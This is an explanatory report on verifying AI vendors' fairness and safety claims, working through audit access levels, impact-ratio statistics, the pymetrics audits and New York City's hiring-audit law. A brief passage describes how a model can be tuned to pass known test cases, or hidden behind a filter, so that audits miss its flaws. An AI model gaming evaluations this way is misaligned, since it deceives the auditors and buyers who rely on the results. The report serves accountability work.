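# Can buyers verify the fairness and safety claims of AI vendors?

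## What vendors claim and what buyers can check

Organisations buy much of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use. An employer licenses software that ranks job applicants, a hospital licenses an alarm for a dangerous infection, and a shop licenses cameras that match customers' faces against a watchlist. In most such deals the buyer, which laws often call the deployer, can see what goes into the tool and what comes out, but not the code, the model or the training data. Engineers call such a tool a black box. The buyer often remains answerable for what the tool does, so it has to judge the tool without being able to inspect how it works.

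Car buyers also rely on sellers' claims, but for fuel economy they have an outside check. In the American system described in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the manufacturer states a mileage and the Environmental Protection Agency audits it, so drivers don't have to test it themselves. AI tools have no system this settled. Employers may sincerely want a fair hiring tool, but vendors are hard to tell apart because they all make strong claims about "unbiased models", according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. This hurts honest vendors too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims at lower expense. The warning is about makers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the logic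 applies to any market where buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim about process describes what the vendor does, such as "we test every model for bias." The hiring vendor pymetrics wrote in its documentation that it de-biases all its models before deploying them. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined whether it did so in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. A measured score is a number from a particular test on particular people, such as "94% accurate on 10,000 past cases." A claim about results in use describes what will happen in the buyer's own organization, such as "you will fill posts a third faster, and with a more varied staff." A safety claim is about rare failures, as in "the chatbot will never recommend a dangerous dose."

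A vendor may run its bias test on every model, as promised, and the tool may still turn away too many women at an employer whose applicants differ from the people in the test. A good fairness score also isn't evidence that the tool works, since software that picked applicants by coin toss would, over enough applicants, select every group at about the same rate.

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, make a version of this point about hiring audits. The developer often sets an audit's scope in advance, and audits mostly compare legally protected groups. Some vendors claim their tools can judge a candidate's trustworthiness from their face in a video interview. Sloane and colleagues argue that equal averages across groups would not justify using such a tool, because the science behind it has largely failed to hold up. They add that employers seldom use one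 tool alone. If an outreach tool leaves out women, the CV ranker that follows can only rank the people it receives, so an audit of the ranker may be sound while the employer's hiring remains skewed.

### What each level of access can show

The tests a checker can run depend on what the vendor or the law lets them see. The levels of access below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Access | Process claims | Measured scores | Results in use | Safety claims |
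|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether a written procedure exists | Whether the figures add up | No | Which tests the vendor reports |
| Test queries | No | Yes, on the checker's own cases | No | Can expose failures, cannot rule them out |
| Logs of real outcomes | Only through traces in the logs | Yes, by recalculation | Yes, if the logs are complete | Only failures that someone recorded |
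| Code and training data | Yes | Yes, if the checker can run the model | No | A wider search for failures |
| Observation of the live system | Whether staff follow the procedure | Yes, for the current version | Yes | Failures as they occur |

Someone who checks only the vendor's documents has to take the vendor's word for nearly everything. A careful reader may still notice that the test population is very different from the buyer's own, or that the vendor has defined "accurate" in an unusual way.

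Test queries, which researchers call black-box access, let the checker feed in chosen cases and record the outputs. Cen and Alur argue that any meaningful audit needs at least this much access. The same training data or procedure can yield many models that behave differently, so a checker who has read everything about how the vendor built a tool still cannot predict what that tool will do. Queries give evidence about the model actually on sale without exposing trade secrets.

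*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what queries miss. Nobody can try every input, so checkers find only the failures that their chosen inputs trigger. A developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. From outside, a harmful model behind a good filter looks the same as a harmless model. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Most of the disagreement between the two papers disappears once claims about a score are separated from claims about a process, because queries are good evidence for the first but poor evidence for the second.

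Safety claims are hard to check partly because rare failures take many queries to detect. If a tool fails once in 10,000 uses, a checker who sends 300 random queries will almost certainly see no failures. As a rule of thumb, if *n* queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 300 failure-free queries support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 uses, but not a lower rate. To support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, the checker needs about 30,000 queries without a failure, drawn from the same mix of cases as real use.

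Logs of real outcomes are the natural evidence for results in use, but their value as evidence depends on who keeps them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection. The lowest grade is the system's own account of itself, followed by logs that the provider controls, logs with a digital seal lodged with an outside witness, and finally records from hardware that certifies how the software produced them. An ordinary spreadsheet that a vendor exports for a customer presumably belongs near the bottom. Ghanem and Al-Bander also distinguish a record's integrity from its coverage. An export that leaves out applicants who abandoned the test halfway can mislead even if every entry in it is genuine.

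Access to code and training data lets auditors check process claims, and sometimes reveals a design choice that no outsider would think to ask about. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts, which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit of the ranking formula might have made the company justify the choice. Access to a model's internal numbers also helps auditors check safety claims. Casper and colleagues explain that auditors can use these numbers to guide their search for inputs that cause failures, instead of guessing.

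However, even full code access does not include outcomes, so the levels of access do not strictly build on one another. This also makes their labels ambiguous. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes an examination of source code, yet *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes that audit as only "grey-box", on the ground that outcomes are inaccessible for recruitment algorithms.

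Observing the live system addresses a problem shared by all the other levels, whose findings can become outdated. Vendors change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. Observation also shows how people use the tool's output. A ranking matters much less if recruiters read every application anyway, and buyers cannot tell from source code whether they do.

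### Who does the checking

An internal auditor works for the vendor, and a commissioned auditor is an outsider the vendor hires. Fully outside auditors, such as regulators, journalists and many academics, take neither instructions nor a fee from the vendor. The term "third-party" can mislead buyers because its use varies. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors whom the audited company does not hire, but Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the audited company pays for most "third-party" algorithm audits. A buyer who reads "third-party audited" in a brochure therefore learns very little without knowing who paid for the audit.

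Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading auditors' independence on a scale rather than treating it as present or absent. The lowest grade is self-review. Above that are review by a second team under the same management, then review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The top grade goes to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable access rights.

Whether the vendor consents to an audit is a separate question from who pays for it. In a cooperative audit, an outsider works with the vendor's agreement and whatever access the vendor grants. Wilson and colleagues chose the term for their work on pymetrics because they had privileged access to the code but were not employees. A cooperative auditor has to negotiate the scope and usually some confidentiality. In an adversarial audit, an outsider works without the vendor's consent, using public records,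 test queries or collected outputs. This auditor sees less but can choose the question freely, though the vendor can always object that the data do not represent the product. A regulator with the power to demand documents fits neither description well.

Even a well-placed auditor may have to trust the vendor to some degree. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of the leading AI developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

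### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

For hiring tools, much of the argument about fairness comes down to a few formulas that any buyer can apply to its own records. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool recommends or advances:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{applicants selected}}{\text{all applicants in the group}}$$

The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

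$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a criterion that is neutral on its face. US law distinguishes it from disparate treatment, in which the employer uses race or sex directly. A tool that never receives an applicant's race can still have adverse impact, because other inputs, such as postal code, may correlate closely with race.

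The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which federal agencies began to abandon in 2026. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In July OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a plan to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet come out. Impact ratios are still calculated the same way, and New York City's law on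 hiring tools separately requires auditors to calculate them.

A tool that passes 98% of one group and 80% of another has an impact ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the rule, even though it rejects people in the less favoured group ten times as often. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes when there are few applicants. If each group has ten applicants and the tool selects five from one and four from the other, the ratio is exactly 0.8, and selecting one fewer from the second group lowers it to 0.6.

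### Why a small buyer may miss a real disparity

A significance test asks whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce. The usual choice for two selection rates is the two-sample z-test:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. By convention, a gap counts as significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the tool treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

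If two groups have selection rates of 50% and 38%, the impact ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. With 100 applicants in each group, $p$ is 0.44, the denominator is about 0.070, and z is 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7, which is not significant. If the same tool produced the same rates with 200 applicants in each group, the denominator would shrink to about 0.050 and z would rise to about 2.4, which is significant.

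The smaller result, from 200 applicants in total, is compatible with a true impact ratio anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.04, so it can't distinguish a severe disparity from none. If the true selection rates are 50% and 38%, an employer with 100 applicants per group will get a significant result only about 40% of the time. To detect the disparity 80% of the time, it needs roughly 270 applicants per group. Uneven groups make a disparity harder to detect. If 400 applicants are split 360 to 40, and the employer selects 180 from the large group and 15 from the small one, z is only 1.5.

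Cen and Alur compare the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The test usually assumes that the tool treats groups equally, so a shortage of data favours the tool. A firm that sees 40 applicants from each group in a year would need more than three years for the gap in the example to become significant, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. A vendor with dozens of such customers could pool their results and test for the gap immediately, but pooling can hide a disparity at one employer when the other employers' figures are good.

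Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 20,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% are significantly different, even though the impact ratio is 0.98, which would worry few people. The ratio measures the size of the gap and the test measures how easily chance could produce it, so a vendor that quotes only one has left out relevant information.

### Error rates

Selection rates take no account of whether the tool was right. For that a checker needs error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the tool wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the tool misses:

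$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{all without the trait}} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{all with the trait}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a tool flags 150 patients, of whom 70 are ill. It misses 30 of the 100 ill patients, a false negative rate of 30%, and wrongly flags 80 of the 900 healthy ones, a false positive rate of about 9%. The vendor could truthfully advertise 89% accuracy, even though a tool that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate.

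Checkers can compute both rates separately for each group. A tool that looks fair on one measure may look unfair on another, a conflict made famous by COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Computing both rates also requires knowing the true outcomes for people the tool did not flag. A hospital usually learns eventually which of its patients fell ill, but an employer almost never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. The employer can therefore count the people a hiring tool selected far more easily than the good candidates it missed.

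## Pymetrics: a passed code audit and later evidence from four million applications

Pymetrics sells a tool that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The company started in 2013 and has belonged to the hiring-software firm Harver since 2022. Outsiders have examined the tool twice, with access that hiring vendors rarely give. Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited its source code in 2020 and passed it. Researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern later obtained its results for four million real applications, and reported in 2026 that for many positions it recommended Black or Asian applicants far less often than others. Both findings are probably correct, because the two teams tested different things.

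### How the tool works

An applicant plays twelve short games, or sixteen if the employer adds a set on numerical and logical reasoning. The games have no winners or losers. One is meant to measure appetite for risk, using balloons that can pop, and others are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability. The software turns each player's behaviour into a list of numbers (64 in the version the auditors saw).

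*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, with four co-authors from pymetrics, describes how the company builds a model for a client. The client has 50 to 100 of its best performers in the role play the games. Pymetrics draws a comparison set from its database of past players to represent likely applicants. It also draws a separate sample that it does not use for training, usually of more than 10,000 past players who have stated their gender and race, with equal numbers from each group. The model learns which habits of play distinguish the client's strong employees from the comparison set, so the buyer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees.

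Software then tests for bias as it searches through combinations of game traits for a model that predicts well and has an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the held-out sample. If it finds none, no model goes live, and pymetrics' staff may go back to the client to redefine the role or choose other employees. A live model gives each applicant a percentile score. By default, pymetrics recommends applicants from the 50th percentile up and "highly recommends" those from the 70th. The employer receives the recommendation and decides whom to interview.

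### The 2020 audit

Wilson and colleagues checked one claim, that pymetrics deploys a model only after it meets the four-fifths rule on the held-out sample at both the 50th and the 70th percentile.

Pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, which are documents where its data scientists run the code for building a model and record the results. One was a blank template. Pymetrics picked five at random from client projects of the previous six months. Another came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They had five questions:

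1. Does the code calculate the impact ratio as the documentation describes?
2. Do the models use race or gender as an input?
3. Can bad training data get a biased model past the test?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
5. Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test?

The code calculated the ratio correctly for men and women and for five racial and ethnic groups. The training data did not include race, gender, or obvious stand-ins such as postal codes.

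To try to defeat the bias test, the auditors imagined a dishonest client who could give pymetrics any employee data. Such a client might submit only white men's data, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. The auditors built training sets that over-represented particular groups, but every path through the code still ended at the bias test. The search either found no acceptable model and stopped, or produced a model that met the rule despite the skewed data. The auditors manipulated only the employee data, not the held-out sample on which the test depends.

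The software did not prevent a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without testing it. Instead, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist filled in and a colleague reviewed. The auditors thought this was reasonable protection against mistakes and pointed out that releasing a biased model on purpose would take two people.

On the question of data preparation, the auditors examined how pymetrics handles skipped parts of a game, which it fills in with the median value for all players. They found that Black players had more gaps than other groups. Depending on the statistical test, between 18% and 33% of comparisons between racial groups also showed a significant difference in a game trait, so a median for all players could misrepresent some groups. The auditors deleted known values, refilled them by seven methods, and found that the median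 did worst at restoring the original pattern. But when they retested pymetrics' own model on data filled in by the better methods, it still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the limits they had listed.

### Terms and exclusions

Pymetrics paid for its own audit, an obvious conflict of interest that its contract with Northeastern University was meant to limit. The company gave the university a $104,465 grant in three instalments that did not depend on the result. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60, and the auditors write that they had received all the money before they delivered their findings. Pymetrics could remove trade secrets from the report but could not otherwise edit or block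 it. If the findings were bad, the company had 30 days before publication to start fixing the problems, and could have those fixes described alongside the findings. Wilson has posted the contract and budget online in *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which he promised not to take a job with a pymetrics competitor.

Some of the safeguards were weaker than they sound. The auditors kept their test methods from pymetrics, but the contract's work plan mentions training data that is "100% white men", so the company knew about the most obvious attack in advance. Pymetrics also drew the random sample of notebooks itself. The auditors assumed good faith, and afterwards watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model to confirm that the code in use matched the code they had read. The contract let pymetrics use the university's name in an initial press release about the project,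 whatever the result.

The audit's exclusions were broad. The auditors did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for job performance. They left out models that pymetrics customises for a client, which can involve different traits, demographic groups or fairness rules. They agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also did not check the yearly tests that pymetrics says it runs on deployed models using data from actual applicants.

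The auditors also could not check the make-up of the held-out sample. It contains only past players who chose to state their race and gender, and who had applied to Pymetrics' clients. Pymetrics supplied an internal study that found little difference between groups in willingness to answer, and figures that showed a wide range of countries and occupations. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, but saw no guarantee that the sample resembled the applicants for any particular job. They thought the yearly tests were a reasonable way to catch a model that failed in practice, but they had not checked those tests.

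Pymetrics' founder, Frida Polli, described the audit more generously. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, the company hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". A buyer would naturally read that as a statement about real applicants, whose results the auditors had not examined.

### The same tool on real applicants

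*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence that the auditors lacked: pymetrics's scores for 4,197,168 applications, which 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data agreement provided for no payment. It gave pymetrics 30 days before publication to review the paper and demand the removal of confidential information, but the company could not veto or rewrite the findings. As in the Northeastern audit, pymetrics could have any repairs described in the publication, but the paper mentions none.

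The researchers treated "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. The average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many for staff to read. When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, as in pymetrics' own earlier analysis. They then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines behind the rule apply it to one job at a time. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

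| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications at those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
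| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, not of all 1,746. The 25.87% is a share of applications, not applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes it as a share of applicants, but 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

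If the tool had recommended all applicants to these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Averaged over each group's applications to these positions, the gap in recommendation rates was about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

The correction in the table deals with a problem that comes from running hundreds of tests. Even a tool that treated everyone alike would show a significant gap by chance at nearly 40 of the 772 positions. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts from each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. It ranks the *m* positions from the smallest p-value to the largest, and finds the last position in the ranking, number *k*, that satisfies

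$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

That position and all those ranked above it count as significant. With 772 positions, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.00006 to qualify on its own, while the hundredth need only be below about 0.0065. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5% of the positions it flags. The researchers say that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose to investigate a single employer.

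Chance could also affect the results because the researchers compare each group with whichever group did best at a position, and a small group may do best by luck. Hispanic applicants provide a rough control for this, because they made nearly as many applications as Black applicants. The correction removed 40 of the 46 apparent cases of adverse impact for Hispanic applicants, but only 54 of the 136 for Black applicants. Luck doesn't seem enough to explain the remaining 82.

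A bigger weakness is that race is missing for about 60% of applicants. In 2020 pymetrics had told the Northeastern auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers decide whether pymetrics can ask about race at all, which may explain the difference. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make them underestimate the number of applications affected, because they cannot count people who gave no answer or assess positions with too few answers. That seems right, but the percentages could be off in either direction, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that don't.

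The researchers also could not measure whether the models pick good employees, or tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. They did not see whom the employers finally hired. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The four-fifths rule is also an American standard, and many of these applicants were outside the United States, with London the most common city in the data.

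The study takes its title from another finding, which no single buyer could have made. Of the people who applied to four positions that pymetrics screened, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions for each position were independent. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company, so some applicants who thought they were getting a second chance got the same score again. Still, when pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52.

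### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose one vendor screens for a finance job and a warehouse job. White applicants mostly want the finance job and Black applicants mostly want the warehouse job, where the tool recommends more people.

| Position | Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | White | 800 | 320 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Finance | Black | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |
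| Warehouse | White | 200 | 160 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Warehouse | Black | 800 | 480 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Pooled | White | 1,000 | 480 | 48% | 0.89 |
| Pooled | Black | 1,000 | 540 | 54% | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant. Yet the pooled figures pass, and even show a higher selection rate for Black applicants. This is because most Black applicants applied for the position that was easier to get, which raises their overall selection rate even though the tool disfavoured them for both positions.

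Opposite disparities can also cancel out. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, Bana explains that a tool might over-select a group for warehouse jobs and under-select it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. She calls this "roughly the pattern we found", but her paper's figures fit that description only loosely. White applicants showed adverse impact at only four positions, and there should have been more if the tool had often favoured Black or Asian applicants by a wide margin.

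Dilution probably did more to hide the adverse impact. Closing the gap at the 82 positions with adverse impact would by itself raise the pooled selection rate of Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. So the pooled gap seems to come mainly from a minority of positions, and the other applications dilute it to a ratio of 0.90. Pooling by broad occupation also hid the problem, except in architecture and engineering.

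Pymetrics was meanwhile passing audits on pooled data. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the commercial auditor BABL AI, covers applications from 2022, the last year of the researchers' data. Pymetrics ran the tests itself, and BABL AI reviewed them. The tests merged results from many employers, which New York City's rules for such audits allow. The impact ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, very close to what Bommasani and colleagues found when they pooled their data. The dispute is over whether an employer can learn anything about its own jobs from a pooled ratio, not over the vendor's arithmetic.

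BABL AI states that it did not certify the tool as "bias-free". Pymetrics was less careful after the tool passed another audit in 2025, which used pooled applications from 2024. It wrote in *Understanding Your Assessment* that the results "indicate that our assessments are fair". Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups in that audit, so the tool may have improved since 2022, but another table of pooled results cannot settle whether it did.

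### How both studies can be right

The Northeastern auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a held-out sample before release. Bommasani and colleagues examined the models' results for people who later applied. A model that passes on the sample can still fail on the applicants if the two populations differ, and they probably do. The sample includes equal numbers from each group and mixes past players of pymetrics' games from many countries and occupations, while the applicants all chose to apply for a particular job.

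For instance, suppose a model favours cautious players, and half of each group in the sample is cautious. The model passes with an impact ratio of 1. An employer then finds most of its group A applicants through accountancy courses and most of its group B applicants through a website for sales jobs. If 70% of A and 40% of B are cautious, the ratio at that employer is 0.57, although nobody has changed the model or cheated on the test. The same model can also pass at one position and fail at another, and the 1,746 positions in the data shared 555 models.

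This explanation is an inference. The published data do not show how any of the 82 models or positions had scored on the held-out sample, so other causes remain possible. One is that the search for a model repeatedly uses the held-out sample and may settle on a model that happens to look good on those people. With about 2,000 people in each racial group, sampling error could shift a measured ratio by roughly 0.05. That could let a model with a true ratio of 0.78 pass, but it is much too small to account for average gaps of 25 to 29 percentage points.

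Customised models may also explain the adverse impact, since a client could have pymetrics replace the four-fifths rule with a different test. So may models from before or after the summer of 2020, which the audit does not cover. It isn't known how many of the positions with adverse impact used either kind.

Bana told Smith she guessed that some behaviours in the games act as proxies for race, and that the models learn from workforces that aren't very diverse. She stressed that the study contains no causal evidence. The Northeastern finding that racial groups differ on some game traits fits her guess about proxies. But proxies alone can't explain why the bias test missed the problem, because the test is meant to catch their effects. Either the applicants also differed from the sample, or the model didn't go through the standard test.

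The yearly tests should have caught what the first test missed. Pymetrics told the auditors that it retires and replaces any deployed model that fails on real applicants. Perhaps it did so for some of these positions, but only after the damage had appeared in the data. According to the contract's work plan, the internal review typically happens after a model has been live for 12 months, by which time a large graduate recruitment round would be over. Or perhaps the yearly tests pooled results, or did not always happen. The company could clear up much of this by publishing the tests for these positions.

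Harver did not answer a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before publication.

Bommasani advises employers to ask vendors for impact ratios for each position, and Bana suggests that they also let a random subset of applicants bypass the tool and see how they do. That would give a buyer evidence of whether the tool rejects people who would have done well, which neither study measured. The average position in the study had only about 90 applications from people who identified as Black, so a buyer that checks only its own impact ratios may miss a real disparity.

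## New York City's bias audit law

The pooled audits that pymetrics passed follow the format of Local Law 144, which made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 5, 2023. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law sets no score that a tool must reach, so employers don't have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although NBC News reported at the time that they would.

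### Which tools count

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the quoted phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

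Two employers can therefore license the same CV ranker and have different duties. An employer that interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores needs an audit, but one that tells its recruiters to give the score and the applicant's experience equal weight doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no way to check.

The law also applies only to people who have applied for a specific position. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. The law therefore does not cover an outreach tool that leaves out women. The job must also be linked to the city, such as through an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

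### What the auditor calculates

Auditors need no licence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. Under the rule, an auditor is independent if they can exercise objective and impartial judgement and had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, they may not work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP allows vendors to commission audits of their own tools, so a fee for the audit evidently doesn't count as such an interest. An auditor paid by the vendor would rank only in the middle of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence.

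If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. The auditor must also state how many people are missing from the calculations because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

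The rule's worked example contains a mistake. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, but the table that splits the same applicants by sex lists only 395, with 172 selected. The Hispanic impact ratio is 0.97 with the first set of numbers and about 0.84 with the second.

Tools that only give scores have no selection rate, so the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is each group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. This ratio may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

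Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, warned the city before the rule was final that the measure can mislead when scores form two separate clusters. Its comment is posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

DCWP's example of a scoring tool, which rates applicants for "culture fit", would fail the four-fifths rule badly, with impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. DCWP uses these figures only to illustrate the arithmetic, and the hypothetical employer would be allowed to keep using the tool.

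### When an employer may use other people's data

The rule distinguishes historical data, which come from using the tool on actual applicants or employees, from test data, which are any other data. Which kind an employer uses depends on how much it has already used the tool.

| Employer's history with the tool | Own data alone | Pooled data from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
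| Has used it, but has too little data | Not enough | Allowed if the employer contributes its data | Allowed |
| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if the employer contributes its data | Not allowed |

The rule sets no minimum for how much data the employer must contribute. A firm with 50 applicants can rely on an audit of 500,000 applicants, in which its own results make no visible difference. The rule also doesn't require the other employers to have used the tool for the same kind of job, so pooling the data can hide a disparity, as it did in the pymetrics data.

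"Enough data" means enough for what the rule calls a "statistically significant bias audit". The phrase is odd because statistical significance describes a gap between groups, not an audit. If a tool treats everyone alike, an audit will probably find no significant gap, even with data on a million applicants. DCWP has not set a threshold and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has also set no standards for test data, saying it wants to leave room for best practices to develop. The published summary need only explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

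### Publication, notices and penalties

Employers must post the summary in the employment section of their website, or link to it from there, and keep it up for at least six months after they last use the tool. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool.

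An employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The statute requires the notice to let them request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rule the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision by describing it as a right to "opt out".

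The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify a candidate. A bad audit result isn't a violation. DCWP states that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The agency refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

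### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%), though automated hiring software is presumably common in the city.

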